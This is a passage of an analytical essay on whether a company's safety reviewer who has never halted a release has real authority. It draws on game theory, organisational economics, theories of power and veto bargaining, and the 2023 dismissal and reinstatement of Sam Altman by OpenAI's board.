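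The title "safety reviewer" can be replaced with a plain instruction in the same way. The company could tell its engineers, "If the person the board has appointed for this purpose objects to a release, stop it." Or it could tell them that this person is the safety reviewer, and that they must stop a release if the safety reviewer objects. The title is useful, particularly when several rules concern the same person. But if Hindriks and Guala are right, creating the title achieves no more than giving the plain instruction, and neither has any effect unless the engineers have reason to comply.

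Searle replied in 2015 that Hindriks and Guala's derivation assumes what it is supposed to explain. The players in their model follow instructions such as "use the land if you occupied it first". Hindriks and Guala mention a right when they summarise those instructions, but the instructions themselves contain no right. Besides, an owner is not instructed to use the land and may leave it empty.

Searle's more general complaint is that an equilibrium cannot produce an obligation. Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and if everyone else moved to the left, they would have every reason to move too. But someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it even if most other people break theirs. Searle thinks that rights and duties of this kind distinguish institutions like property and government from mere coordination, and that Hindriks and Guala leave them out.

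Both complaints apply to the reviewer. A power to halt releases is not an instruction to halt any, and predicting that engineers will stop when the reviewer objects does not mean they ought to. Staff leave a building when the fire alarm rings, partly because they see everyone else leaving, but nobody thinks the alarm has authority over them.

The rejoinder *Understanding institutions* (Hindriks and Guala, 2015) answered that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories of what makes rules binding, and should specify the social and psychological mechanisms that let people override selfish desires. This leaves room for obligation but doesn't explain it. Since the splitting works just as well on a rule that already contains a duty, such as "if the reviewer objects, you must stop", Hindriks and Guala could repair the derivation by starting from such a rule, but they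 would then be assuming the duty.

Searle therefore has the better argument about what a right is. That helps the company less than it might seem, because he accepts that people often recognise an obligation without acting on it. Engineers could sincerely believe they ought to obey the reviewer and still each carry on because they expect everyone else to. In that case, Searle would say that the reviewer has the power, Hindriks and Guala would say that the rule is not in equilibrium, and all three would expect the release to go out.

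The disagreement is partly about the word "institution". Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objected that defining institutions is different from understanding or analysing them. The critic doesn't need a definition to ask what would happen if the reviewer gave an order, and economists have a way of approaching that question.

### Ink on paper

The economist Kaushik Basu asks in *The Republic of Beliefs* why putting "ink on paper" should change what anyone does. A new speed limit is only words in a book, yet drivers slow down, and traffic wardens pursue those who don't.

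Economists usually answer that a law changes people's incentives. In a 2018 lecture on the book, Basu illustrated this with a coal mine. An entrepreneur opens the mine if the revenue R is greater than the cost C. The government then bans mining and fines violators F if it catches them, which it does with probability p. The mine is worth opening only if R − C − pF is greater than zero. With a revenue of 10, a cost of 7, a fine of 8 and an even chance of getting caught, a profit of 3 becomes an expected loss of 1.

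But p and F depend on inspectors who visit mines and judges who impose fines, and these people also have choices. An inspector could have tried to shut the mine before the ban, and can still choose not to inspect it afterwards. Once the model includes the inspectors, the judges and everyone else, the ban does not change what any of them is able to do.

In an example from Basu, two people each choose between A and B. If both choose A, they get 7 each, and if both choose B, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each does better by choosing B whatever the other does, so both choose B and get 2. A fine of 2 for choosing B would reverse this. B would then yield 6 rather than 7 if the other person chose A, and 0 rather than 1 if the other chose B. A law imposing the fine would therefore seem to solve the problem.

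He then adds a third player, in effect an official who decides whether to collect the fines. The official gets 1 for collecting them. For not collecting them, the official gets 2 if either of the others has chosen B, and 0 if both have chosen A. The game now has two equilibria. In one, the official collects no fines and the others both choose B. In the other, the official is ready to collect fines and the others both choose A. Both equilibria existed before anyone passed a law, so the most the law can do is lead all three people to expect the second.

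*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) states the general result. Suppose a law does not change the actions open to people, the physical results of those actions, how much people care about the results, or what people know. Then every equilibrium that exists with the law also exists without it. Economists call such a law cheap talk, meaning a message with no direct effect on payoffs. It can still affect behaviour by coordinating what people expect of each other.

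People's behaviour has sometimes differed from the law in force. Connecticut prohibited contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly and officials did nothing. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there went on applying Mexican law for a long time, although it was no longer in force.

Mailath and colleagues define authority similarly. A person has authority over an outcome if, given how others would respond, that person could say something that would bring it about, whatever anyone else says. In their simplest example, John suggests an Italian restaurant to his friends. They have different tastes, but they all want to eat together and they all expect the others to follow John, so they go. If he had suggested a French restaurant, they would have gone there.

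Nothing about John himself explains why the friends follow him, and they could equally well have followed somebody else. In principle, a company's receptionist could have authority over its software releases if all the engineers expected one another to stop when the receptionist objected. The charter can help by naming one person whose objections everyone expects everyone else to take seriously.

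### Two teams and an order to halt

A team's decision to obey a halt can depend on whether it expects other teams to obey. Suppose two teams each ship one half of a release. The reviewer orders a halt, and each team has to decide whether to obey before it knows what the other will do. If both obey, the company fixes the fault and each team gets a payoff of 3. If both carry on, the faulty release goes out on time and each gets 2. If only one obeys, it gets 0, because it misses its deadline and the other half goes out anyway. The team that carried on still gets 2.

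| | Team B obeys | Team B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Team A carries on** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is Team A's payoff and the second is Team B's. If both teams obey, a team that switched to carrying on would fall from 3 to 2. If both carry on, a team that switched to obeying would fall from 2 to 0. Neither team has reason to switch in either case, so both are equilibria. When one team obeys and the other carries on, either would gain by switching alone.

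Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Hindriks and Guala count only the joint hunt as an institution, because someone hunting hares needn't think about what anyone else is doing. By the same reasoning, two teams have an institution if they both obey, but not if they both carry on with their jobs.

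Let q be the probability that Team B will obey, as Team A estimates it. If Team A obeys, it gets 3 if Team B also obeys and 0 otherwise, an average of 3q. Carrying on gives it 2 for certain. Obeying is therefore at least as good for Team A when 3q ≥ 2, or q ≥ 2/3.

This is a demanding threshold. A team that has no idea what the other will do, and treats the chances as even, expects 1.5 from obeying and carries on. So does a team that thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to obey, since that gives it only 1.8. Both teams may want the halt, and each may think the other will probably respect it, and the release still goes out. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each team obeys with a probability of exactly 2/3, but it is unstable, because a slight change in expectations tips both teams one way or the other.)

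The reviewer gains 4 if both teams obey an order and loses 2, in embarrassment and standing, if either of them ignores it. Saying nothing gives the reviewer 0. If p is the probability that both teams will obey, the expected payoff from an order is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. An order is worth giving if p is at least 1/3.

The same charter fits two different companies. In the first, each team would obey a halt order because it expects the other to obey. The reviewer knows this, so they order a halt when a release is dangerous and get a payoff of 4. In the second, each team would carry on because it expects the other to carry on. The reviewer knows this too and stays silent, because a payoff of 0 is better than −2. Nobody in either company would gain by being the only one to change what they do. The reviewer can stop a dangerous release only in the first company, although the charter's wording,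 the payoffs and the staff's opinions about safety are identical in both.

Because no orders are given in the second company, the teams never find out whether their low opinion of each other is correct. Asking the engineers whether they support the reviewer would do little to tell the two companies apart. Asking each team what it thinks the other would do would be more useful.

Experiments suggest that words can move people between equilibria, though not reliably. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game much like the herders' one, with a message pointing to one of the two equilibria. The message made that outcome more likely even when participants could see that it had been chosen at random. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than a random one only if that participant had earned the role on merit,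 which is encouraging for a reviewer whom the engineers think competent. But in *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) tested Basu's idea by manipulating what participants believed about the legal environment, and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough.

### What this does for the critic's first premise

According to premise 1, the reviewer has real authority only if the reviewer would order a warranted halt and the staff would obey. If real authority means control over what happens, the game supports the condition that the staff would obey. Producing the charter would not establish that the reviewer has control, since the second company could produce the same one.

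The part about the reviewer's willingness is harder to defend. Suppose both teams would obey, but the reviewer thinks the chance of this is only 1/4. The expected payoff from an order is then 6 × 1/4 − 2, or −0.5, so the reviewer never gives one and never discovers the mistake. The reviewer has authority as Mailath and colleagues define it, because their definition depends on how others would respond to an order, not on whether anyone would give one, but Premise 1 implies that the reviewer has no authority.

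The word "control" doesn't settle the matter, because it can mean either being able to change what happens or actually changing it. The reviewer's unused ability doesn't help customers who receive a faulty release, but the two kinds of failure need different fixes. This company has to convince the reviewer that the teams would listen, while the company where the power exists only on paper has to change what two teams expect of each other.

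### Where the game is too simple

The game's payoffs don't depend on whether the order is valid, but real engineers may care about its validity. Mailath and colleagues leave this possibility out to keep their analysis simple, but they accept that a law can make people feel guilty about breaking it, and that such feelings matter a great deal in civilised societies. If guilt reduces a team's payoff from ignoring a valid order by g, to 2 − g, the team obeys when q is at least (2 − g)/3. With g at 0.5, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so a team that thinks the other is as likely to obey as not will now obey. If g is more than 2, a team obeys even when it is certain that the other won't.

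Searle would object to this treatment because he thinks a duty is a different kind of reason from the wish to avoid feeling bad. Still, the treatment gives the validity of an appointment a practical role. Engineers who would feel guilty about defying a properly appointed reviewer might feel nothing about defying a colleague who had merely assumed the title. If so, the charter does more than coordinate expectations, and even the critic has some reason to value the company's careful paperwork.

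The chief executive could also change the payoffs by punishing a team that ignores a halt or praising it for meeting its deadline. But then the chief executive is another player whose behaviour needs explaining. Basu raises the same problem about law enforcement with the old question of who will police the police.

The number of teams matters too. Suppose five teams each ship part of the release, and a team that obeys gets 3 only if all the others obey. If the teams act independently, a team will obey only if it thinks each of the other four is at least about 90 per cent likely to obey. If a single release manager ships the software, the teams have nothing to coordinate. And if the software cannot ship without a key that only the reviewer holds, the reviewer's power no longer depends on obedience, because a key, unlike a sentence in a charter, changes what people are able to do.

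Finally, the game has only one order, whereas a real reviewer has to think about the next one. Mailath and colleagues model a court that can impose speed limits on a population of prudent and reckless drivers. The reckless ones always speed. The prudent ones obey a limit if they expect most other drivers to, which is reasonable only when reckless drivers are in the minority. Only the court can see whether they are. It may be tempted to impose a limit even when they are not, because partial obedience would still make the roads safer. But once most drivers have visibly ignored a limit, the prudent ones never obey the court again. In the paper's example, the court does better not to impose a limit in those conditions if it gives each period at least two-thirds of the weight of the one before.

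Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved somewhat like this court. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber studied joint investments in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and could advise them to invest. Leaders sometimes chose not to recommend investments that might have been profitable, which made followers more likely to take their later recommendations.

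A reviewer whose orders would be obeyed might let a doubtful release through to keep those orders credible for a worse one. When a reviewer's orders would be ignored, getting both teams to obey one would change what each team expects next time. But the first order will probably fail, and the reviewer who gives it will bear the consequences.

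## Formal authority and real authority inside a firm

In the game with two teams, the reviewer knew which releases were dangerous, and no executive could cancel an order to halt. Most reviewers in real companies depend on the product team for information about a release, and someone more senior can usually overrule them. Either problem can leave a reviewer with the right to make a decision but little control over it.

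### Authority as obedience

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *Economy and Society*, defined *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", "domination" or "authority", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Authority in this sense comes in degrees and varies with the command and the people who receive it. A safety reviewer, for example, might have a 95 per cent chance of stopping a minor update and a 30 per cent chance of stopping the biggest launch of the year.

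The probability that people will obey can be high before anyone has given an order, so an unused power may still be authority in Weber's sense. A charter can also raise that probability. In *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, Weber wrote that people obey for reasons ranging from habit to calculated advantage, but that those in charge also try to convince others of their right to command. Under what he called legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office because they accept the rules that created it.

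Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it. For that to happen, the recipient must understand the order, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, believe that it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and be able to carry it out. An order to hold a software release could fail any of these conditions. It might be unclear which release is meant, the engineer receiving the order might think that the company exists to ship software or might lose a bonus by obeying, or the software might already be on customers' machines.

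Barnard argued that organisations can function even though recipients can reject any order, because most orders fall within a "zone of indifference", where people comply without considering whether they should. An order to halt a launch probably falls outside this zone for engineers who have never received one. Barnard also thought that good executives avoid giving orders that people will not obey, because giving them destroys the executives' authority. A reviewer whom nobody would obey could follow this advice by never ordering a halt.

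Barnard's definition oddly implies that nobody can defy authority, since an order that the engineers reject never had any. Weber's definition allows defiance, because it requires only a high probability of obedience. According to the article *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe, nearly two decades after his book, that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. The article proposes that members accept orders on ethical grounds as well as out of indifference. Engineers who feel responsible for their customers' safety might accept a halt that would cost them a bonus.

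### Deciding without knowing

Weber noticed that officials can control much of what a bureaucracy does without owning any of it, because they know more than the people they answer to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, based an economic model on this observation. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

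The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and recommends one. In the software company, the reviewer is the principal and the product team is the agent. Suppose each release could go out in several versions with different features switched on. Some versions would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without investigating. The reviewer and the team each may or may not learn what the versions would do. They may prefer the same version or different ones.

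An informed reviewer picks the version they prefer, whatever the team wants. An uninformed reviewer would be unwise to pick one at random, because it might be disastrous. If the team is informed and its interests overlap somewhat with the reviewer's, an uninformed reviewer does better to approve the team's proposal than to reject it. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and a reviewer can do it without being cowardly or lazy.

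Let E be the probability that the reviewer is informed and e the probability that the team is. The team makes the decision whenever it is informed and the reviewer is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the reviewer is informed 20 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent of the time.

| Who is informed | Share of releases | Who chooses the version |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, with or without the team | 20% | The reviewer |
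| Only the team | (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% | The team |
| Neither | (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 8% | Nobody, so nothing goes out |

The team decides in 72 per cent of cases, although the reviewer holds the right to decide in all of them.

Suppose also that the two sides would favour the same version 70 per cent of the time. The reviewer overrules the team only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 5.4 per cent, of cases (about two releases out of 40). Even if the team never lies, in another 0.72 × 0.3, or 21.6 per cent, of cases (about nine releases out of 40), the reviewer approves a version that they would have changed if they had known what the team knew.

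Whether a safety reviewer should behave like this depends on how much harm a mistaken approval could do. In the basic model, the team's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than having no project. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the team's proposals are safe and worth 1 each to the company, while the tenth causes a loss of L. Approving without looking is worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average, which is positive only if L is less than 9. It therefore makes sense to approve without looking if the worst outcome is a misaligned button, but if a fault could kill someone, the reviewer should refuse whatever they do not understand.

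Aghion and Tirole accept a version of this point. If one of the possible projects would harm the principal, an uninformed principal can still use the right to decide by approving nothing until the agent shows that the proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if the principal can check the agent's evidence. A test the reviewer can rerun would be enough, but the lead engineer's assurance would not, since a team with a dangerous release could offer the same assurance. A power to refuse sign-off suits this approach because the release waits until the team produces the evidence. A reviewer who can only halt releases must halt one for lack of evidence, which is harder to defend to colleagues than halting it for a known fault.

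The team may also prefer to keep the reviewer ignorant. In one extension of the model, the team can give the reviewer information that makes investigating easier. A better-informed reviewer will impose their own preferred version more often, so the team gains from helping only if β > e, where β is the share of its full benefit that the team expects from that version. With e at 0.9, a team that expects 70 per cent of its full benefit will withhold the information.

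If the team holds the right to decide, it has no such reason for secrecy, because it can ignore the reviewer when it knows what it wants and use the reviewer's advice when it doesn't. An adviser might therefore hear about problems that a team would hide from a reviewer who could halt its work. Aghion and Tirole doubt that an independent agent would always gain from sharing information in a more realistic model, but the possibility that teams will hide problems is a real drawback of giving a reviewer that power.

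Overload and urgency also move real authority towards the team. If doubling the reviewer's workload cuts their chance of being informed from 20 to 10 per cent, the team's share of decisions rises from 72 to 81 per cent. When a decision is urgent, the principal investigates only briefly before approving. A team with something to hide might therefore submit its release late, though a suspicious reviewer might then look harder. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once they receive the documents, when they usually have no choice but to approve the annual report.

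They do not treat this loss of control as purely bad. A team that expects its proposals to be overruled has less reason to investigate them, so closer supervision can leave both sides knowing less. They contrast their model with the monitoring of misconduct such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what is wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Safety review resembles both cases. Checking whether engineers ran a required test should make them more likely to run it. But the team is probably best placed to find a hazard that nobody has thought of yet, and a reviewer who constantly overrules the team may discourage it from looking.

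An informed reviewer may also choose to let small matters pass and intervene only in important ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, although both produce a long series of approvals. One way they suggest to find out who has real authority is to see "who gets courted in the organization". If product managers court the reviewer weeks before a launch, they presumably think the reviewer could stop it.

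### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that this is impossible inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On their view, formal authority exists only at the top, and everyone else has decision rights that the boss can take back, so they lack what Hohfeld called an immunity.

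The boss can still promise not to interfere, and may keep the promise because breaking it would hurt the boss later. Economists call this a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces but that the parties keep for the sake of their future dealings.

A simplified version of the argument shows when such a promise holds. Suppose the reviewer halts a release, and the chief executive would gain 10 by overriding the halt and shipping on time. Respecting the halt keeps the promise credible, which is worth 1 on every later release, perhaps because engineers keep telling the reviewer about problems. If the executive overrides the halt, everyone concludes the promise was empty, and the later benefits are lost for good.

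The discount factor, δ, is the weight the executive gives to each release relative to the one before it. The later benefits are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the later benefits are worth 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is less than 10, so the executive overrides the reviewer. If δ is 0.95, they are worth 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the executive keeps the promise. The dividing line is at 10/11, or about 0.91.

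An executive may have a low discount factor because they are impatient, expect to leave soon, or fear that the company will run out of money. The reviewer could therefore lose their power when the company's finances worsen, even if no one changes the charter.

Whether the executive respects a halt depends as much on the gain from overriding it as on the executive's patience. With δ at 0.95, the executive respects any halt if overriding it would gain less than 19. If overriding a halt on the company's main product would gain 50, the executive will do so unless δ is at least 50/51, or about 0.98. The reviewer could therefore halt a dozen minor releases and still have no power over the main one. A record of respected halts is better evidence of real authority if some of them cost the company a great deal.

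Baker and colleagues were especially interested in how information affects the temptation to break a promise. Suppose overriding a halt would gain 14 half the time and 2 the other half, and the future benefit of keeping the promise is worth 9. An executive who knows the gain in each case will override when it is 14. One who doesn't know expects to gain 8, which is less than 9, and leaves the halt in place. A chief executive who wants to keep a promise to the reviewer might therefore do well not to ask how much the firm would gain by overriding each halt.

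Other people also need to find out when the executive breaks the promise. If the executive can privately persuade the reviewer to withdraw a halt without the engineers learning of it, the company gets its release on time and keeps the benefits of the engineers' trust. Requiring the reviewer to tell the board about every override would make this harder.

Baker and colleagues' argument implies that the board of directors holds the strongest position within the company, because the board can overrule the chief executive and nobody in management can lawfully overrule the board. The argument applies less well to powers that come from outside the firm, such as those of the Norwegian safety representative.

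### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had formal authority over the company when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, an arrangement meant to put the non-profit's mission ahead of investors' profits. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. According to Fortune (2023), Karen Brenner of New York University's business school said that the directors could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", without consulting investors.

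The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman as chief executive. Field recalls in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the public explanation was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal a minute before the announcement.

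The board's decision took effect at first, and the technology chief, Mira Murati, replaced Altman as interim chief executive. But she soon began trying to bring him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on.

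Few people dispute that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Luciano-Adams reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (2026) that lawyers played the jury a clip of a 2024 podcast in which Altman acknowledged that the board had the legal ability to fire him, "but in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure. He later clarified in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The board kept its formal authority throughout and used it to reverse the dismissal.

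### Why the decision did not hold

The staff's threat to quit is the most obvious explanation. A company can normally replace an employee who refuses an order, but OpenAI could not quickly replace nine-tenths of its workforce, and much of its value lay in what those people knew. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out this kind of threat. Its agent never has reason to quit, because the principal's choices never leave the agent worse off than having no project. They note that if the principal's preferred choice could badly hurt the agent, the agent would need an option to leave. Many OpenAI employees stood to lose money if the company collapsed, since a sale of staff shares was in preparation.

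Microsoft made leaving much easier. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to build its models. An employee thinking of resigning alone would have had to worry about losing pay, colleagues and computing power, but if the whole workforce moved to Microsoft, they could have kept all three. The public letter also let each employee see what the others were likely to do, which, as the stag hunt suggests, can matter more than private opinion. Even Sutskever signed it, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

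The board had also explained itself badly. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said this despite her own serious complaints about Altman. By Barnard's conditions, the staff had little reason to accept the decision, because it threatened their interests and the board had not convinced them that it served OpenAI's purpose. Fortune (2023) also described the board as fairly small and inexperienced.

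The directors gave a different account of what had gone wrong. In an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, Toner said that for years Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job "by withholding information, misrepresenting things" and in some cases lying. At the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, she testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto reported for The Verge that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

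If Toner is right, the years before the dismissal fit Aghion and Tirole's model closely. The board held the right to decide but lacked information, so Altman had the real authority. The directors then became better informed. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, and *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he spent months gathering evidence. In the model, a principal who becomes informed can simply overrule the agent. The OpenAI directors overruled Altman, but found that they also needed the cooperation of people who had not seen their evidence.

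Toner said the board kept its plan secret because Altman, if he had suspected it, would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it could act. Australia's governor-general, John Kerr, gave a similar reason for not warning Whitlam before dismissing him in 1975. But Kerr had a replacement who wanted the job and could get the funding bills through the Senate that afternoon, while the OpenAI board's first replacement wanted Altman back. A plan to dismiss someone in secret needs an unusually reliable successor, since there is little time to find another.

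Toner also denied that a collapse would prove the board wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately, because the company might fail. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission". A non-profit whose purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity could, in principle, prefer no company to a dangerous one. But directors willing to let a company fail have little to offer employees who want it to survive and who have the power to make it fail.

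Nobody knows whether the employees would have left. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without her efforts to bring Altman back, but this is a favourable account of her own role. According to 凤凰网's summary of her testimony, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. Toner has said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if he came back. If so, the 700 signatures overstate how many people objected to the dismissal itself. The directors could have held out to see how many left, but they would have risked losing the company.

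The trial did not resolve these disagreements. The judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman or could have made its decision last.

The reversal was also incomplete, because Altman agreed to an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. But Luciano-Adams says his conditions for returning, which Musk's lawyer pressed him about in court, included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. The old directors won some concessions but lost the power to decide whether Altman should stay.

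In an article for The Economist, summarised by Fortune (2024), Toner and McCauley argued from their experience that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. That experience is strong evidence that a valid power can fail when its holders use it. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because Toner said the dismissal was about trust in Altman, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

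Halting a release also demands less of employees than accepting a new chief executive. After dismissing Altman, the board needed hundreds of people to keep working for a company whose leadership they opposed. A reviewer who orders a halt needs them only to hold back one product for a while. Staff could threaten to resign over a halt too, but they would have less reason to, especially if the reviewer could explain what was wrong with the release and what would allow it to go ahead.

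## What can be inferred from a power that is never used

The critic's second premise is that a reviewer with effective power would have ordered at least one halt in a long run of risky releases. Whether that is true depends on why the company's 40 releases went out without one. There are four main explanations:

- No release was dangerous enough to halt.
- The teams changed their releases in advance because they expected the reviewer to object.
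- The reviewer saw dangers but did not dare to order a halt.
- The engineers would have ignored an order, and the reviewer knew it.

A reviewer who has never halted a release may still have real authority if teams changed their releases in advance to avoid a halt. The authority is not real if the reviewer did not dare to order a halt, like the workers at a refinery who had the right to stop work but did not use it before an accident, or if the engineers would have ignored the order. If the releases were safe, the absence of halts does not show whether the authority was real, because neither a bold reviewer nor a timid one would have stopped them.

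### Having a power and using it

Like Searle, the philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished having a power from using it, and he warned against equating the two. In *Power*, Morriss and Pansardi discuss power as a dispositional concept, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did.

In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) draws on the philosopher Anthony Kenny to describe two mistakes about power. The "exercise fallacy" reduces a power to the occasions when someone uses it. Lukes thinks that American political scientists made this mistake when they identified the powerful by counting who won disputed decisions. The "vehicle fallacy" reduces a power to the resources behind it, such as money or weapons. The United States' military superiority in Vietnam did not give it power over the outcome.

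The critic commits the exercise fallacy if they equate never halting anything with having no power to do so. The company may make a different mistake, the vehicle fallacy, by treating the charter as proof of control.

Morriss's warning still allows the critic to treat the record as evidence. Someone who has watched a glass survive 40 falls onto stone has good reason to doubt that it is fragile, but they would learn very little from 40 falls onto carpet. The critic therefore needs to know how many of the 40 releases would have led an effective reviewer to order a halt.

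### Anticipated reactions

Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office in the early twentieth century, once said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. The political scientist Carl Friedrich thought that Crowe had overlooked most of the public's influence, because officials considered almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to a proposal and avoided policies that would have caused trouble. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

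An anticipated reaction is a change that people make in advance because they expect a power-holder to object. At the software company, a product manager might drop a feature that records customers' conversations because "the reviewer will never accept it". The reviewer would then see a harmless release and approve it.

Friedrich's rule helps the company less than it might hope, because he inferred widespread influence from at least one known reversal. Crowe could name Venezuela, but the company cannot name any release that the reviewer stopped. Lukes similarly observes that power without action often comes from earlier action. For example, journalists under an authoritarian government censor themselves partly because they know what happened to others. Lukes allows that some people command deference through status alone, so the reviewer's title might be enough. If not, the company needs to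 explain why the teams thought the reviewer would object. For example, a previous reviewer may have halted several releases.

People can also wrongly expect a power to be used. The teams might remove dangerous features for fear of a reviewer who would never dare to order a halt. Customers would benefit from this mistake until a team submitted a dangerous release and found that the reviewer didn't halt it.

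Some political scientists doubted that anyone could study influence of this kind. Nelson Polsby objected that infinitely many things fail to happen, so an outside observer can pick whichever non-events suit a theory. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people do not behave as a theory predicts, either someone's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and the observer cannot tell which. Lukes replied that power can be present even when it is hard to demonstrate. But he accepted that anyone who claims it is present must give reasons to think people would otherwise have acted differently, and identify what changed their behaviour.

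A comparison can supply those grounds. Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, which Lukes discusses, compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on US Steel, did not pass one until 1962, although US Steel had done little to oppose one openly. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off the agenda. The software company could compare the early drafts of teams whose releases go to the reviewer with those of teams whose releases don't.

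### Why a working veto may go unused

Economists and political scientists have used the idea of anticipated reactions to build mathematical models of vetoes. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews models in which Congress proposes a bill and the president accepts or vetoes it. The numbers in one of its examples also work for the software company.

Suppose a team can release any share of its new features, from none (0) to all (1), and wants to release all of them. If the reviewer halts the release, customers keep the old version, which counts as 0. A strict reviewer's ideal share is 0.25, and a lenient reviewer's is 0.6. Each halts a release only if it is further from their ideal than the old version is. The strict reviewer therefore accepts any share up to 0.5, while the lenient reviewer accepts anything the team could propose.

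A team that knows its reviewer is strict proposes 0.5, while one that knows its reviewer is lenient proposes 1. Both reviewers approve, so neither ever halts anything, but the strict one's power has removed half of the features. Cameron and McCarty conclude that when everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the number of vetoes is no evidence of how much power the veto confers.

Halts occur in this example only if the team is unsure which reviewer it faces. Let π be the probability the team assigns to the reviewer being strict. Proposing 0.5 gives the team 0.5 for certain. Proposing 1 gives it 1 if the reviewer is lenient and 0 if the reviewer is strict, or 1 − π on average. The team therefore does better to propose 1 when π is below 1/2, and it is halted if the reviewer turns out to be strict. A cautious team that always proposes 0.5 is never halted.

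A reviewer can influence the team's guess. In one model that Cameron and McCarty describe, a president may veto a bill he prefers to no bill, because a reputation for toughness will bring him better bills later. By this reasoning, an effective reviewer might well have halted one of the first few releases. But a team that expected this could submit cautious releases at the start, giving the reviewer no reason to halt them.

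A threat can achieve the same result as a veto. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that presidents have routinely threatened vetoes since the 1980s, while actual vetoes have dropped sharply. In the standard model, Congress concedes more after a threat, even though the president may be bluffing. Cameron and McCarty report that data on presidents from Truman to Clinton strongly support this model. A reviewer's remark, "I couldn't let that go out," may therefore matter more than a formal order, though the company's count of halts probably won't include it.

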